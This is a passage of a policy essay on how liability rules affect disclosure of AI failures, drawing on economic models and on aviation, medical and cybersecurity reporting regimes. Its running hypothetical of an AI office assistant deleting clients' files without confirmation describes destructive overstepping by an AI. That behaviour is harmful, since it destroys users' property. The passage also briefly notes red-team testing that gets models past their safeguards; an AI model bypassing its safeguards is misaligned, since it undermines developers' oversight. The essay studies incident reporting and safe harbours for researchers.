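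The calculation also assumes that the researcher could pay $20 million. A non-profit with $1 million can lose no more than that, so the change in the rule barely affects its expected cost, which is about $0.53 million under the ordinary rule and $0.50 million under actual malice. If its defence cost $0.05 million, its expected cost would fall to about $0.10 million even without the actual malice rule, and the non-profit would publish. For a small organisation, the cost of a defence can therefore matter more than the standard of fault, although staff who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may fear the verdict more than these figures suggest.

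The researcher's $0.2 million excludes the finding's value to everyone else. If the finding would save the model's users $5 million, they would be better off paying the researcher's $1.5 million cost. But the researcher cannot easily charge them, because anyone who reads the report can pass it on. Hollander, in *The Economics of Libel Litigation*, models a similar market failure in the professional media and concludes that liability rules should encourage them to produce more information. This is the Sullivan rationale in economic terms, and it assumes that the additional information is mostly accurate. Most of the harm from a false report also falls on other people, including the developer that loses sales and the users who give up a good product.

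### How liability affects what readers believe

A speaker who risks damages for lying is easier to believe. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, call this a "warming effect" and argue that it can increase both the quality and the quantity of speech. Honest evaluators may publish more if readers take them seriously.

Suppose that 50 evaluators have found real failures in AI models and 50 others would invent failures to help a competitor. With no liability, all 100 publish, and only half of the reports are true. A moderate law might deter 40 of the liars and five of the honest evaluators, so that 45 of the remaining 55 reports, or 82%, are true. A very strict law might deter 48 liars and 30 honest evaluators. Then 20 of the remaining 22 reports, or 91%, are true, but 30 real findings go unpublished.

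The two false reports still made under the strict law may each do more damage, because readers have better reason to trust them. Arbel and Mungan (2019), in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, raise this objection to proposals to fight false news with tougher libel laws. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences*, which models readers who adjust their trust rationally, concludes that a moderate law is often best, because a lax law fails to deter frivolous accusations and a strict one deters truthful criticism. How strict the law should be depends heavily on how well courts can recognise a frivolous claim.

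These results depend on readers knowing roughly how strict the law is, and someone reading a news story about a chatbot is unlikely to know that. The results still support keeping some liability for deliberate lies, as the Sullivan rule does. The unconditional privilege that Justice Black preferred would have removed that liability for critics of official conduct.

### A developer's calculation

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model of confession. An enforcement authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on anyone it finds to have done harm. Someone who confesses pays a smaller penalty *r* and avoids the examination. A guilty person will therefore confess only if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*. If the authority examines 20% of companies and the penalty is $10 million, a guilty company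 will confess only if the penalty for doing so is at most $2 million.

Charging companies that confess $2 million does not weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to take a risk expects to pay $2 million either way. The authority saves the cost of examining companies that confess, and those companies no longer risk a $10 million penalty. Kaplow and Shavell add that the cost of processing confessions can cancel the savings. If an examination costs $100,000, each confession saves $20,000 on average, but the authority must collect payments from the 80% of guilty companies it would never have examined. The scheme then saves money only if handling a payment costs less than $25,000. By the same logic, a regulator that required a report of every trivial AI error could spend more processing the reports than they were worth.

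Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people often stay silent because the discount for confessing is too small. Other people stay silent because they underestimate the penalty, do not realise they have done anything wrong, or know that the authorities are unlikely to catch them.

A developer that discloses a failure to the people it harmed usually owes the same damages and becomes easier to sue. Suppose a developer's AI office assistant has destroyed files worth $10 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the clients will trace the loss to the assistant and win. If it publishes an incident report, the chance rises to 90%, though its reputation for honesty brings in an extra $1 million of business. An admissibility bar, which prevents clients from using the report as evidence, might bring the chance back to 20%.

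| Developer's choice | Chance of paying | Expected damages | Gain in reputation | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20% | $2m | none | $2m |
| Disclosure without protection | 90% | $9m | $1m | $8m |
| Disclosure with an admissibility bar | 20% | $2m | $1m | $1m |

The developer discloses only if the bar is in place. It would disclose as long as its chance of paying stayed below 30%, so the clients would prefer a bar that kept the chance just under that level. At 29%, they could expect $2.9 million, more than they would get if the developer stayed silent.

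A bar may be too weak to have this effect. Clients could learn from the report why their files disappeared, then prove the cause from the developer's logs. If the developer's chance of paying fell only to 40%, disclosure would cost it $3 million and it would still not disclose.

A legislature could punish concealment instead. If a concealed failure had a 20% chance of discovery, the legislature would need to add a $30 million penalty to the $10 million in damages, because 20% of $40 million equals the $8 million cost of disclosing. A smaller penalty would work only if the authorities discovered concealed failures more often.

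### What victims can lose

In the example, the bar leaves the clients' expected compensation at $2 million, the same as when the developer stayed silent. But if the developer would have disclosed even without the bar, perhaps because its reputation was worth more than $7 million to it or because a regulator required a report, the bar reduces their expected compensation from $9 million to $2 million.

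The cost of a bar therefore depends on how many developers would have disclosed without it. Suppose there are 100 such incidents and ten of the developers would have disclosed anyway. Their clients lose $70 million in expected compensation, and the public gains 90 reports, at a cost to victims of about $0.8 million each. If 50 developers would have disclosed anyway, the clients lose $350 million and the public gains only 50 reports, at $7 million each. If each additional report prevents $3 million of losses elsewhere, the bar is worth having in the first case but not in the second. Even when the total benefit exceeds the cost, clients who lost files give up compensation so that others are safer.

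Lower damages reduce the compensation that injured people receive. Kaplow and Shavell's model does not include this problem, because it uses fines, which compensate no one, and treats them as transfers that cost society nothing.

Protection can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. A developer that would have disclosed anyway now expects to pay $2 million for an accident instead of $9 million, so it has less reason to add a confirmation step before the assistant deletes a folder. An admissibility bar could also reduce public information about how to avoid accidents if fewer claims reached trial. Hemel (2016) argues that courts produce this information when they decide who was at fault.

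A company may also have trouble getting its own employees to report failures. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1997 that monitoring staff deters some wrongdoing but also produces evidence against the company, so heavier penalties can lead companies to monitor less. They favoured reducing penalties for companies that monitor and report, by enough to make the effort worthwhile. Angelucci and Han point out that existing schemes for corporate reporting often shield the employees involved as well, but that schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. An engineer who found the deletion fault might therefore gain nothing by telling anyone outside the company.

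### What silence reveals

Customers may draw conclusions when a developer publishes nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how these conclusions could force companies to disclose without any law requiring it.

Suppose five developers sell similar assistants that wrongly delete files in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of tasks. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it. If all five are silent, buyers assume the average of 3%, so the two best developers publish their rates to attract customers. The remaining three average 4%, which gives the developer at 3% a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the developer at 4% publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 5%.

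If this always happened, there would be little need for disclosure laws or legal protection. But it happens only if buyers know that every developer has tested its product. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that the process stops early when a company may be silent because it hasn't tested its product.

The market might also include five developers that never tested their assistants but whose rates also average 3%. The tested developers at 1%, 2% and 3% still publish. The silent group is then the five untested products and the two worst tested ones, with an average rate of about 3.4%. The developer at 4% now prefers to stay silent, because buyers think its product is better than it is. Buyers also think the untested products are worse than they are, and their developers cannot easily prove that they aren't hiding test results.

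The 1981 argument that buyers will assume the worst of a silent seller relies on disclosure costing nothing. Liability can make disclosure expensive, which gives developers another reason to stay silent. A developer whose assistant is safer than average might still publish nothing on its lawyers' advice, and buyers could not tell it from a developer that was hiding a bad result or had never run the test. The argument is most convincing for a standard benchmark that all major developers are known to run, because a missing score is conspicuous. It is much less convincing for a one-off accident, because outsiders may not know there was anything to report.

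### Reasons not to look for failures

A company can avoid having to disclose bad news by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell model firms that do not know how dangerous their products are and must pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If disclosure is mandatory, it must publish the result either way, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms test.

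Mandatory disclosure lets buyers learn about bad results that firms would have hidden, but buyers miss some good results because fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public, depending on which effect is larger. They also show that under mandatory disclosure, with no liability and a straight-line demand curve, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Under those conditions, a developer would not run a $3 million test of an AI model that would benefit society by $4 million, because the developer would gain only $2 million.

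If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, Polinsky and Shavell would require them to disclose everything they learned. Actual rules require only particular tests. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one. A legislature could similarly make AI developers run a list of safety tests and publish the results. That would prevent developers from avoiding bad news on the listed tests, but they could still choose not to look for failures the legislators had not thought of.

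Liability that depends on what a developer knew creates a similar incentive. Suppose a test for the file-deletion fault costs $0.3 million and the fault has a 10% chance of existing. If it exists, it will destroy $10 million of files unless the developer makes a $4 million repair. Testing, with a repair if necessary, costs $0.7 million on average and prevents $1 million of expected harm, so a responsible developer would test.

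If the law made the developer pay only for faults it knew about, the developer would save $0.7 million by not testing. Plaintiffs have accused some technology companies of shelving research into harm, which would fit this incentive. If the developer had to pay for the harm regardless of what it knew, it would expect to lose $1 million without the test, so it would run it. A negligence rule can achieve the same result if it also covers a careless failure to test, which is the purpose of the phrase "should have known". But a court would have to work out what the test would have cost and how likely it was to find something. The court may never hear about a test that nobody ran, while a preliminary experiment can be evidence that a better one was possible.

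*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two 1992 papers on how liability rules affect whether companies investigate risks. Shavell found that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, leads to the right amount of investigation. The effect of a negligence rule depends on whether courts examine the company's decision to investigate as well as its precautions. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence could lead to too much investigation, because a company that learns exactly what the law requires can meet the standard and avoid paying for any remaining harm.

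Those papers left out insurance, which can make ignorance more attractive. Suppose an AI product is equally likely to generate claims of $1 million or $9 million. A developer that has not tested it can insure it for a fair premium of $5 million. If it runs a test that the insurer knows about, the premium becomes either $1 million or $9 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer not to know, even if the test is free and would help it choose better precautions. They assume that insurers charge fair prices and that courts can observe precautions perfectly. A large developer with plenty of cash would worry less than a start-up about a variable premium.

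Strict liability can sometimes encourage disclosure. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, customers who know they will receive full compensation do not care how dangerous a product is, so telling them does not affect the firm's sales. But if customers can take precautions and cannot recover damages when they carelessly fail to, the firm has a reason to publish even bad news. An AI developer that is liable for deleted files would want its clients to know which requests are dangerous and to keep backups where worthwhile.

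Liability can encourage disclosure only if the developer expects to pay whether or not it discloses. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that a strictly liable seller may test in secret so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. The seller may also test too little because it fears that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

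The developer in the earlier example stayed silent because its clients had only a 20% chance of tracing the loss and winning. If the clients had their own reliable logs and could win 90% of the time without the developer's help, silence would cost the developer $9 million and disclosure $8 million. It would then publish the report even without legal protection, and its clients would keep their full claims.

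## Reporting before and after legal protection in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

The economic models predict that people and companies will disclose more failures when disclosure does them less harm. Lawmakers and regulators have reduced that harm in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but they usually changed several things at once. They also protected against quite different harms. A pilot who reports a mistake may fear losing a licence, while a hospital is more worried about paying a patient.

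### Pilots and the NASA reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS*, a history of the reporting system that followed, says that a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots. The warning went no further because there was no way to pass it to other airlines, not because of fear of punishment.

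The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in April 1975. According to Eisenbraun (1980) in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, it failed because pilots and air traffic controllers did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them, and because many believed that the FAA had manipulated data from an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which studies aviation safety but has no power to discipline pilots, to run the programme.

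A NASA analyst reads each report, calls the reporter if something is unclear, and then removes anything that could identify them. To win the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations, the FAA also agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. Engineers could learn from an AI database built the same way that an office assistant had mistaken "clean up" for permission to delete, but customers could not use it to find out which company's assistant to avoid.

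A federal rule quoted by NASA (2021) bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. NASA says it forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the reporter's name attached. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report in time can still avoid the penalty. According to NASA, this waiver does not cover deliberate violations or anyone found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. Neither protection stops an injured passenger from suing for damages.

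Supporters of immunity told Congress that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over the FAA's aviation reporting programme. The new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. But immunity probably does not explain the increase. Eisenbraun traces the FAA's waiver to a 1975 circular, issued while the FAA still ran the programme. The main changes in 1976 were that NASA began receiving the reports and aviation organisations recommended taking part.

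An older FAA programme is better evidence that immunity encourages reporting. From 1968 to 1971 the agency collected reports of near collisions, at first with a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the programme. The FAA received the reports throughout, so a change of recipient cannot explain the drop. However, Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on a witness who wanted to keep immunity in the NASA system.

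The FAA tried to weaken that immunity in 1979. Until then, one report protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, said this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman replied that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases by missing its own deadline for checking with NASA.

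Bond wanted to end the waiver but settled for narrowing it. Since 1979 it has protected only the person who files, and the FAA can still record a violation even though it imposes no penalty. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of about 32,000 reports a year by 1997, up from more than 5,000, although critics had feared that people would stop filing them. More flights and greater awareness of the system could account for some of that growth, but pilots clearly did not need the broader waiver to keep reporting.

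### Accident investigations and Denmark's 2001 law

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, which the NASA system excludes. A federal statute bars any part of the Board's accident report from evidence in a suit for damages over anything the report mentions. The Board's regulations apply this bar to its conclusions about the cause but not to its investigators' factual reports. An injured passenger can therefore use the investigators' measurements but must hire experts to prove what went wrong.

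In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared incident reporting in nine American industries. They attribute the aviation industry's cooperation with the Board partly to the Board's lack of regulatory power and partly to its practice of letting outside parties join investigations, which gives those parties access to information. The added effect of the admissibility bar is hard to measure because Congress adopted the first version in the 1930s. The bar would also be a poor precedent for protecting a developer's own account of its failure, because it protects reports by public investigators, which a court might reasonably trust more.

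Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Danish pilots had long filed voluntary reports, but the authorities could release them to the press or use them to prosecute. A law that took effect in August 2001 barred prosecutors from relying on the reports and, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, made it an offence to disclose them.

Denmark's aviation authority described the results in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports of flight occurrences, mostly of the kind pilots had filed before, rose by more than 75% in the two years after the change. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% came from air traffic control, and many of these described events that nobody had previously reported. The reports revealed a pattern of aircraft nearly entering runways without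 clearance.

However, the same law made reporting compulsory from August 2001, and the authority also introduced new forms and categories. The 75% is therefore the combined effect of a duty and a protection. Denmark published no accident figures alongside it. Combining the duty with protection still makes sense, because a duty to report one's own mistakes is hard to enforce when nobody else knows about them.

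### Hospitals, apologies and compensation

Doctors often say that legal risk makes them less open. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were protected from discovery. This is weaker evidence than a record of what doctors do, because they were predicting their own behavior. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 physicians in the United States and Canada, where malpractice suits are less common. They found that attitudes to telling patients about errors were similar in the two countries, and that doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Although 98% endorsed disclosing serious errors, only 58% said they had ever disclosed one. But this survey asked about telling patients, while the first asked about submitting incident reports. A doctor may feel a personal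 duty to tell a patient the truth and still avoid writing a detailed analysis that the patient's lawyer could obtain.

The University of Michigan's hospitals began a disclosure programme in 2001 without any new legal protection. Staff investigated injuries, told patients what they found, and offered an apology and compensation when the care had been at fault. If they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended the case. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared records from 1995 to 2007:

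| | Before the programme | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Lawsuits against the Michigan hospitals fell by about 65%. Some people who receive an explanation and an offer of money do not go to court, so a developer that admits a failure may avoid some lawsuits even though it makes itself easier to sue. But malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, and there was no comparison group. The hospitals also had unusual control over the outcome because they employed their doctors and insured themselves.

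The study measured claims and costs, not the number of errors staff reported or patients they injured. Compensation to patients fell by roughly the same proportion as the hospitals' legal costs. That could mean that care improved or that patients filed fewer weak claims, but it could also mean that some patients accepted less than a court would have awarded them.

Most American states have apology laws, which prevent a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence, although many protect only expressions of sympathy and not admissions of fault. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined eight years of data from an insurer that covered 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. It found that among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The laws made no substantial difference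 for surgeons.

These results are compatible because the two policies gave patients different things. Michigan patients received an explanation and often a payment. Patients in states with apology laws might learn that something had gone wrong and receive nothing, which gave them good reason to consult a lawyer. The laws kept the apology out of court, but patients could still act on what it revealed. Surgical patients may learn less from an apology because they are more likely to know already that an operation went badly.

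An experiment in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2003) supports this explanation. The 145 participants imagined that a cyclist had injured them and offered to pay their medical costs. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer. The figure rose to 73% when the cyclist also took responsibility, but fell to 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. The experiment randomly varied the apology, which avoids the problem of other changes happening at the same time. However, it measured the injured person's response and did not test whether fear of liability keeps a wrongdoer quiet, and it involved an individual cyclist rather than a company with an AI product.

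With the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress tried to protect hospitals' internal analyses of errors rather than their apologies. If a hospital sends such an analysis to an approved patient safety organisation, patients generally cannot obtain it in discovery or use it in court, though they can still get their medical records and question witnesses. This protection is more dependable than the court-made privilege for self-criticism, and the hospital does not lose it by sharing the analysis with the organisation. State courts have disagreed about whether the Act covers documents that state law requires hospitals to keep.

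The act is difficult to evaluate because no one kept a national count of hospitals' internal reports before it. Its main lesson for AI is how to design a similar law. A developer could share its engineers' analysis of the deleted files with a body that serves the whole industry, while clients kept access to the logs. But patients do not see the analyses the act protects, so such a law would help engineers learn from one another without showing the public which products had failed.

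### Cybersecurity protections that lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government or one another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists protection from liability for the sharing and exemptions from antitrust law and from federal and state disclosure requirements. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. The act also protects certain defensive measures, but it does not cover poor security that lets thieves take customers' data.

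Unusually, Congress has also let these protections lapse. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until 12 November (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date from the end of September to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

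If fear of liability were the main reason companies withheld information, sharing should have fallen sharply while the act had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service warned that exchanges between companies might collapse without the act, and Cybersecurity Dive reported fears during the first lapse that the government was receiving less information. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat intelligence, as saying he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

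This is one person's impression, and the members of Daniel's alliance already had contracts, habits and reasons to trust one another. The gaps were also short, and lawyers had some reason to expect Congress to cover them retroactively, since a bill before the Senate would have done so. The episode is better evidence that established sharing can survive a brief lapse than that the protection was unnecessary when Congress created it.

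In early December 2026 the act was still in force but due to expire within days. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul has refused to support a long extension without new limits on what he regards as government pressure on online speech. The protection for companies has support in both parties and is not the subject of the dispute.

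### More reports and fewer accidents

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose an AI assistant wrongly deletes files 1,000 times in a year and users report 10% of the cases, so the developer receives 100 reports. The next year, the developer makes reporting easier and improves the assistant. If there are 800 deletions and users report 20% of them, the developer receives 160 reports. Reports have risen by 60% although deletions have fallen by 20%. The developer would also have received 160 reports if deletions had risen to 1,600 and the share reported had stayed at 10%.

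NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on how common reports are. A legal change can itself increase the number of reports. When the FAA limited its waiver to the person who filed, Eisenbraun expected several people to report the same incident, each to protect themselves. Some of the growth in reports after 1979 may therefore be duplicates.

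A separate estimate of how often incidents occur helps distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in a longer version of their paper, cite an estimate that FAA systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife. If the share is that high and stable, a rise in reports probably means more collisions. AI developers could make similar estimates from a random sample of their logs, at least for failures as easy to recognise as a deleted file.

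Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. A pilot told NASA that controllers near Las Vegas had guided the plane at 3,500 feet through mountains where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA, which had received a similar report before, alerted the FAA, and the FAA changed its procedures. Immunity may have encouraged such reports, but an analyst still had to connect them and a regulator had to respond. Bond argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems pilots reported and that weakening the threat of punishment made flying less safe. Neither Bond nor the system's defenders offered accident rates that would settle the dispute.

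Some of the best evidence on how reporting affects harm comes from laws that burden companies. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless security. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A legislature that wants to reduce harm as well as encourage candour might therefore achieve more with a well-defined duty to report than with immunity.

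### Which precedent fits an AI developer

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a system rarely combines learning from failures with holding companies responsible, because the two aims need different designs. People explain their mistakes more freely to an agency that cannot punish them, but a regulator has to know who was responsible before it can impose penalties. An industry can do both by running separate systems, as aviation does.

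Compulsory reporting systems usually cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database of problems with medical products came from manufacturers that were legally required to submit them. Voluntary systems are more useful for near misses, which are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends the same division for AI, with compulsory reporting limited at first to narrowly defined, severe events.

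Vague wording can weaken a compulsory reporting rule. When American car makers faced unclear rules about which defect documents to hand over, some denied that a problem concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for a problem it had said was not a safety issue. An AI developer could similarly describe an unwanted deletion as a misunderstanding by the user. A rule that required a report whenever an assistant deleted more than a stated number of files without confirmation would leave less room for argument.

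Copying NASA's aviation reporting system does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. The number of companies does not show how many railway workers the system covered. Still, NASA was the trusted recipient in both systems and the results were very different, which suggests that confidentiality is not enough when companies see little benefit in taking part.

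Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A general-purpose model can fail in a pharmacy, a law firm or a bank, so the people who notice the failures have no common profession or regulator. A close partnership with developers might also make regulators too sympathetic to them.

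The comparison depends on who is reporting and what went wrong:

| Precedent | Where an AI developer is similar | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Its engineers see near misses that outsiders cannot, and may fear punishment for admitting them | It is a company that mainly fears damages and lost sales, and it is not on board when the system fails |
| Hospital | It holds the records, can investigate the cause, and can offer compensation to customers it knows | One fault can injure thousands of people at once, including people it cannot identify |
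| Hacked company | Outsiders may attack its model, and competitors may face the same attackers | When its own product misbehaves, there is no common enemy and competitors may benefit from the bad publicity |

The closest match to the pilot is an individual AI engineer, not the company. An engineer who reports that a confirmation step stopped an assistant from deleting a client's files is describing a near miss. Protecting that report deprives nobody of compensation, because nobody lost anything. The hypothetical deletions at forty client firms are more like an accident, which the NASA system would not protect.

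The Michigan programme is more relevant to those forty firms. The developer could explain what happened and offer to pay for the lost files before anyone sued. But the cost is much less predictable than in a hospital. A surgeon's error usually injures one patient, so admitting it invites one claim, whereas a developer that admits a fault to one client may reveal it to every other client with the same software. If each of the forty lost files worth $250,000, the first explanation could expose the developer to $10 million in claims. An AI developer therefore cannot infer from a hospital's experience with individual patients whether candour would save it money.

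The cybersecurity law fits best when a developer discovers that outsiders are attacking its model. Daniel argued that the law's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should update them to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company that reports such an attack is describing someone else's wrongdoing, so it has much less to fear than if it reported that its own assistant had deleted a customer's files. Its willingness to report attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would volunteer reports of its own assistant's failures.

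## Surveys of independent AI researchers and the legal threats they report

The reporting systems in aviation and medicine mostly serve people who work in those industries. An outside researcher who tests an AI model may not have permission, and the developer can respond with a ban, a lawsuit or a demand for documents. There appears to be no survey of a broad sample of AI evaluators on whether such threats have stopped them from publishing. The closest evidence comes from computer security researchers, who also look for flaws in other companies' products and face many of the same laws.

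### What security researchers say

In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought companies and researchers together to study how people report software flaws. One working group surveyed 414 security researchers, about half of them American, and published the results in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Asked which reasons for hesitation came to mind when they considered disclosing or reporting a flaw, 60% selected "I am concerned that I may be threatened with legal action." Respondents could select several reasons.

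Yet 92% said they normally reported flaws to the company or to a coordinating body, and only 4% normally told nobody. That 4% is about 17 people, so even if all of them kept quiet out of fear, most of the roughly 250 who felt it did not. The working group concluded that fear was not a barrier in itself but might change how researchers disclose. However, the survey asked about normal behaviour, so it would miss someone who reports nine flaws but withholds the tenth because that company often sues.

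For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 completed enough of it to count. The survey asked whether they had chosen not to study a target for any of five reasons, including legal concerns and a lack of computing power. Just over 38% agreed that they had done so because of legal concerns. Of the respondents, 22% had received threats of legal action, though only two people had been defendants in court. One respondent had "sat on a vuln for a decade", while another took a threat as a reason to publish.

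The answers were not always consistent. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action over their research also agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Some may have meant that they avoided risky targets and so had nothing to fear, but others may have answered carelessly.

A more recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. About half reported receiving a legal threat. Of those, 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of those who backed down said their employer had made the decision to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. In answer to a separate question, 44% of respondents said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work.

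Ordinary internet users expect to be more timid. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 Americans to imagine receiving a personal legal notice about something they had posted. Of these, 75% said the notice would make them "less likely to speak or write about certain topics online". Only 34% said they would challenge the notice if they thought it was mistaken. Of those who would not or were unsure, 81% gave the cost as a reason. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the price of a defence mattered more to a small non-profit than the standard of fault.

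Penney also found that 76% would be more careful about what they said after seeing a friend post about such a notice. A company that threatens one person might therefore discourage many others from speaking freely.

### Why fear is weak evidence of withheld work

The gap between Penney's 75% and the 63% of threatened researchers and journalists who changed nothing is a reason to distrust people's predictions of their own behavior. The two groups differ, since people who publish security flaws for a living are probably bolder than average and more likely to have a lawyer. But people are also poor judges of how they would act in a situation they have never faced.

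Voluntary surveys can exaggerate how common threats are. Suppose companies have threatened 200 of 1,000 researchers. If 20% of the threatened researchers answer a survey about threats but only 5% of the others do, each group supplies 40 replies. Half of the respondents will report a threat, although only one in five researchers received one. Doe and Whittaker expected some bias of this sort and were surprised that 23% of their respondents had never received any threat.

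Surveys can also miss the people most affected by fear, because someone who left the field or never entered it will not be on a security mailing list. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem with their own evidence about AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. That evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research.

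Even a truthful report of abandoned work does not prove a chilling effect, because the work must also have been lawful and useful. A researcher who drops a plan to break into a hospital's live records system may be responding as legislators intended. Researchers may also be unable to say how much the law influenced them if the target was dull or expensive to test, as Gamero-Garrido and colleagues note.

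People's actual decisions are better evidence. While recruiting for another part of their study, Gamero-Garrido's team lost three researchers who had been willing to help. Two of them feared retaliation from companies, some of which funded their projects. *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), a later study of copyright notices, combined survey answers with an analysis of 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received notices, and found evidence of chilling across several activities.

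A similar study of AI could compare models that researchers can run on their own computers with models they can reach only through an account. According to Longpre and colleagues, outside safety research was concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Llama's popularity fits the theory that researchers fear bans, because researchers who had downloaded a Llama model could not lose access to it. The popularity of OpenAI's models suggests that researchers also choose models that many people use, especially when the company enforces its rules loosely.

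### Account bans and breach of contract

An AI developer can most easily stop an outside researcher by closing their account. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as getting a model to bypass its own safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They named only one of the researchers, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

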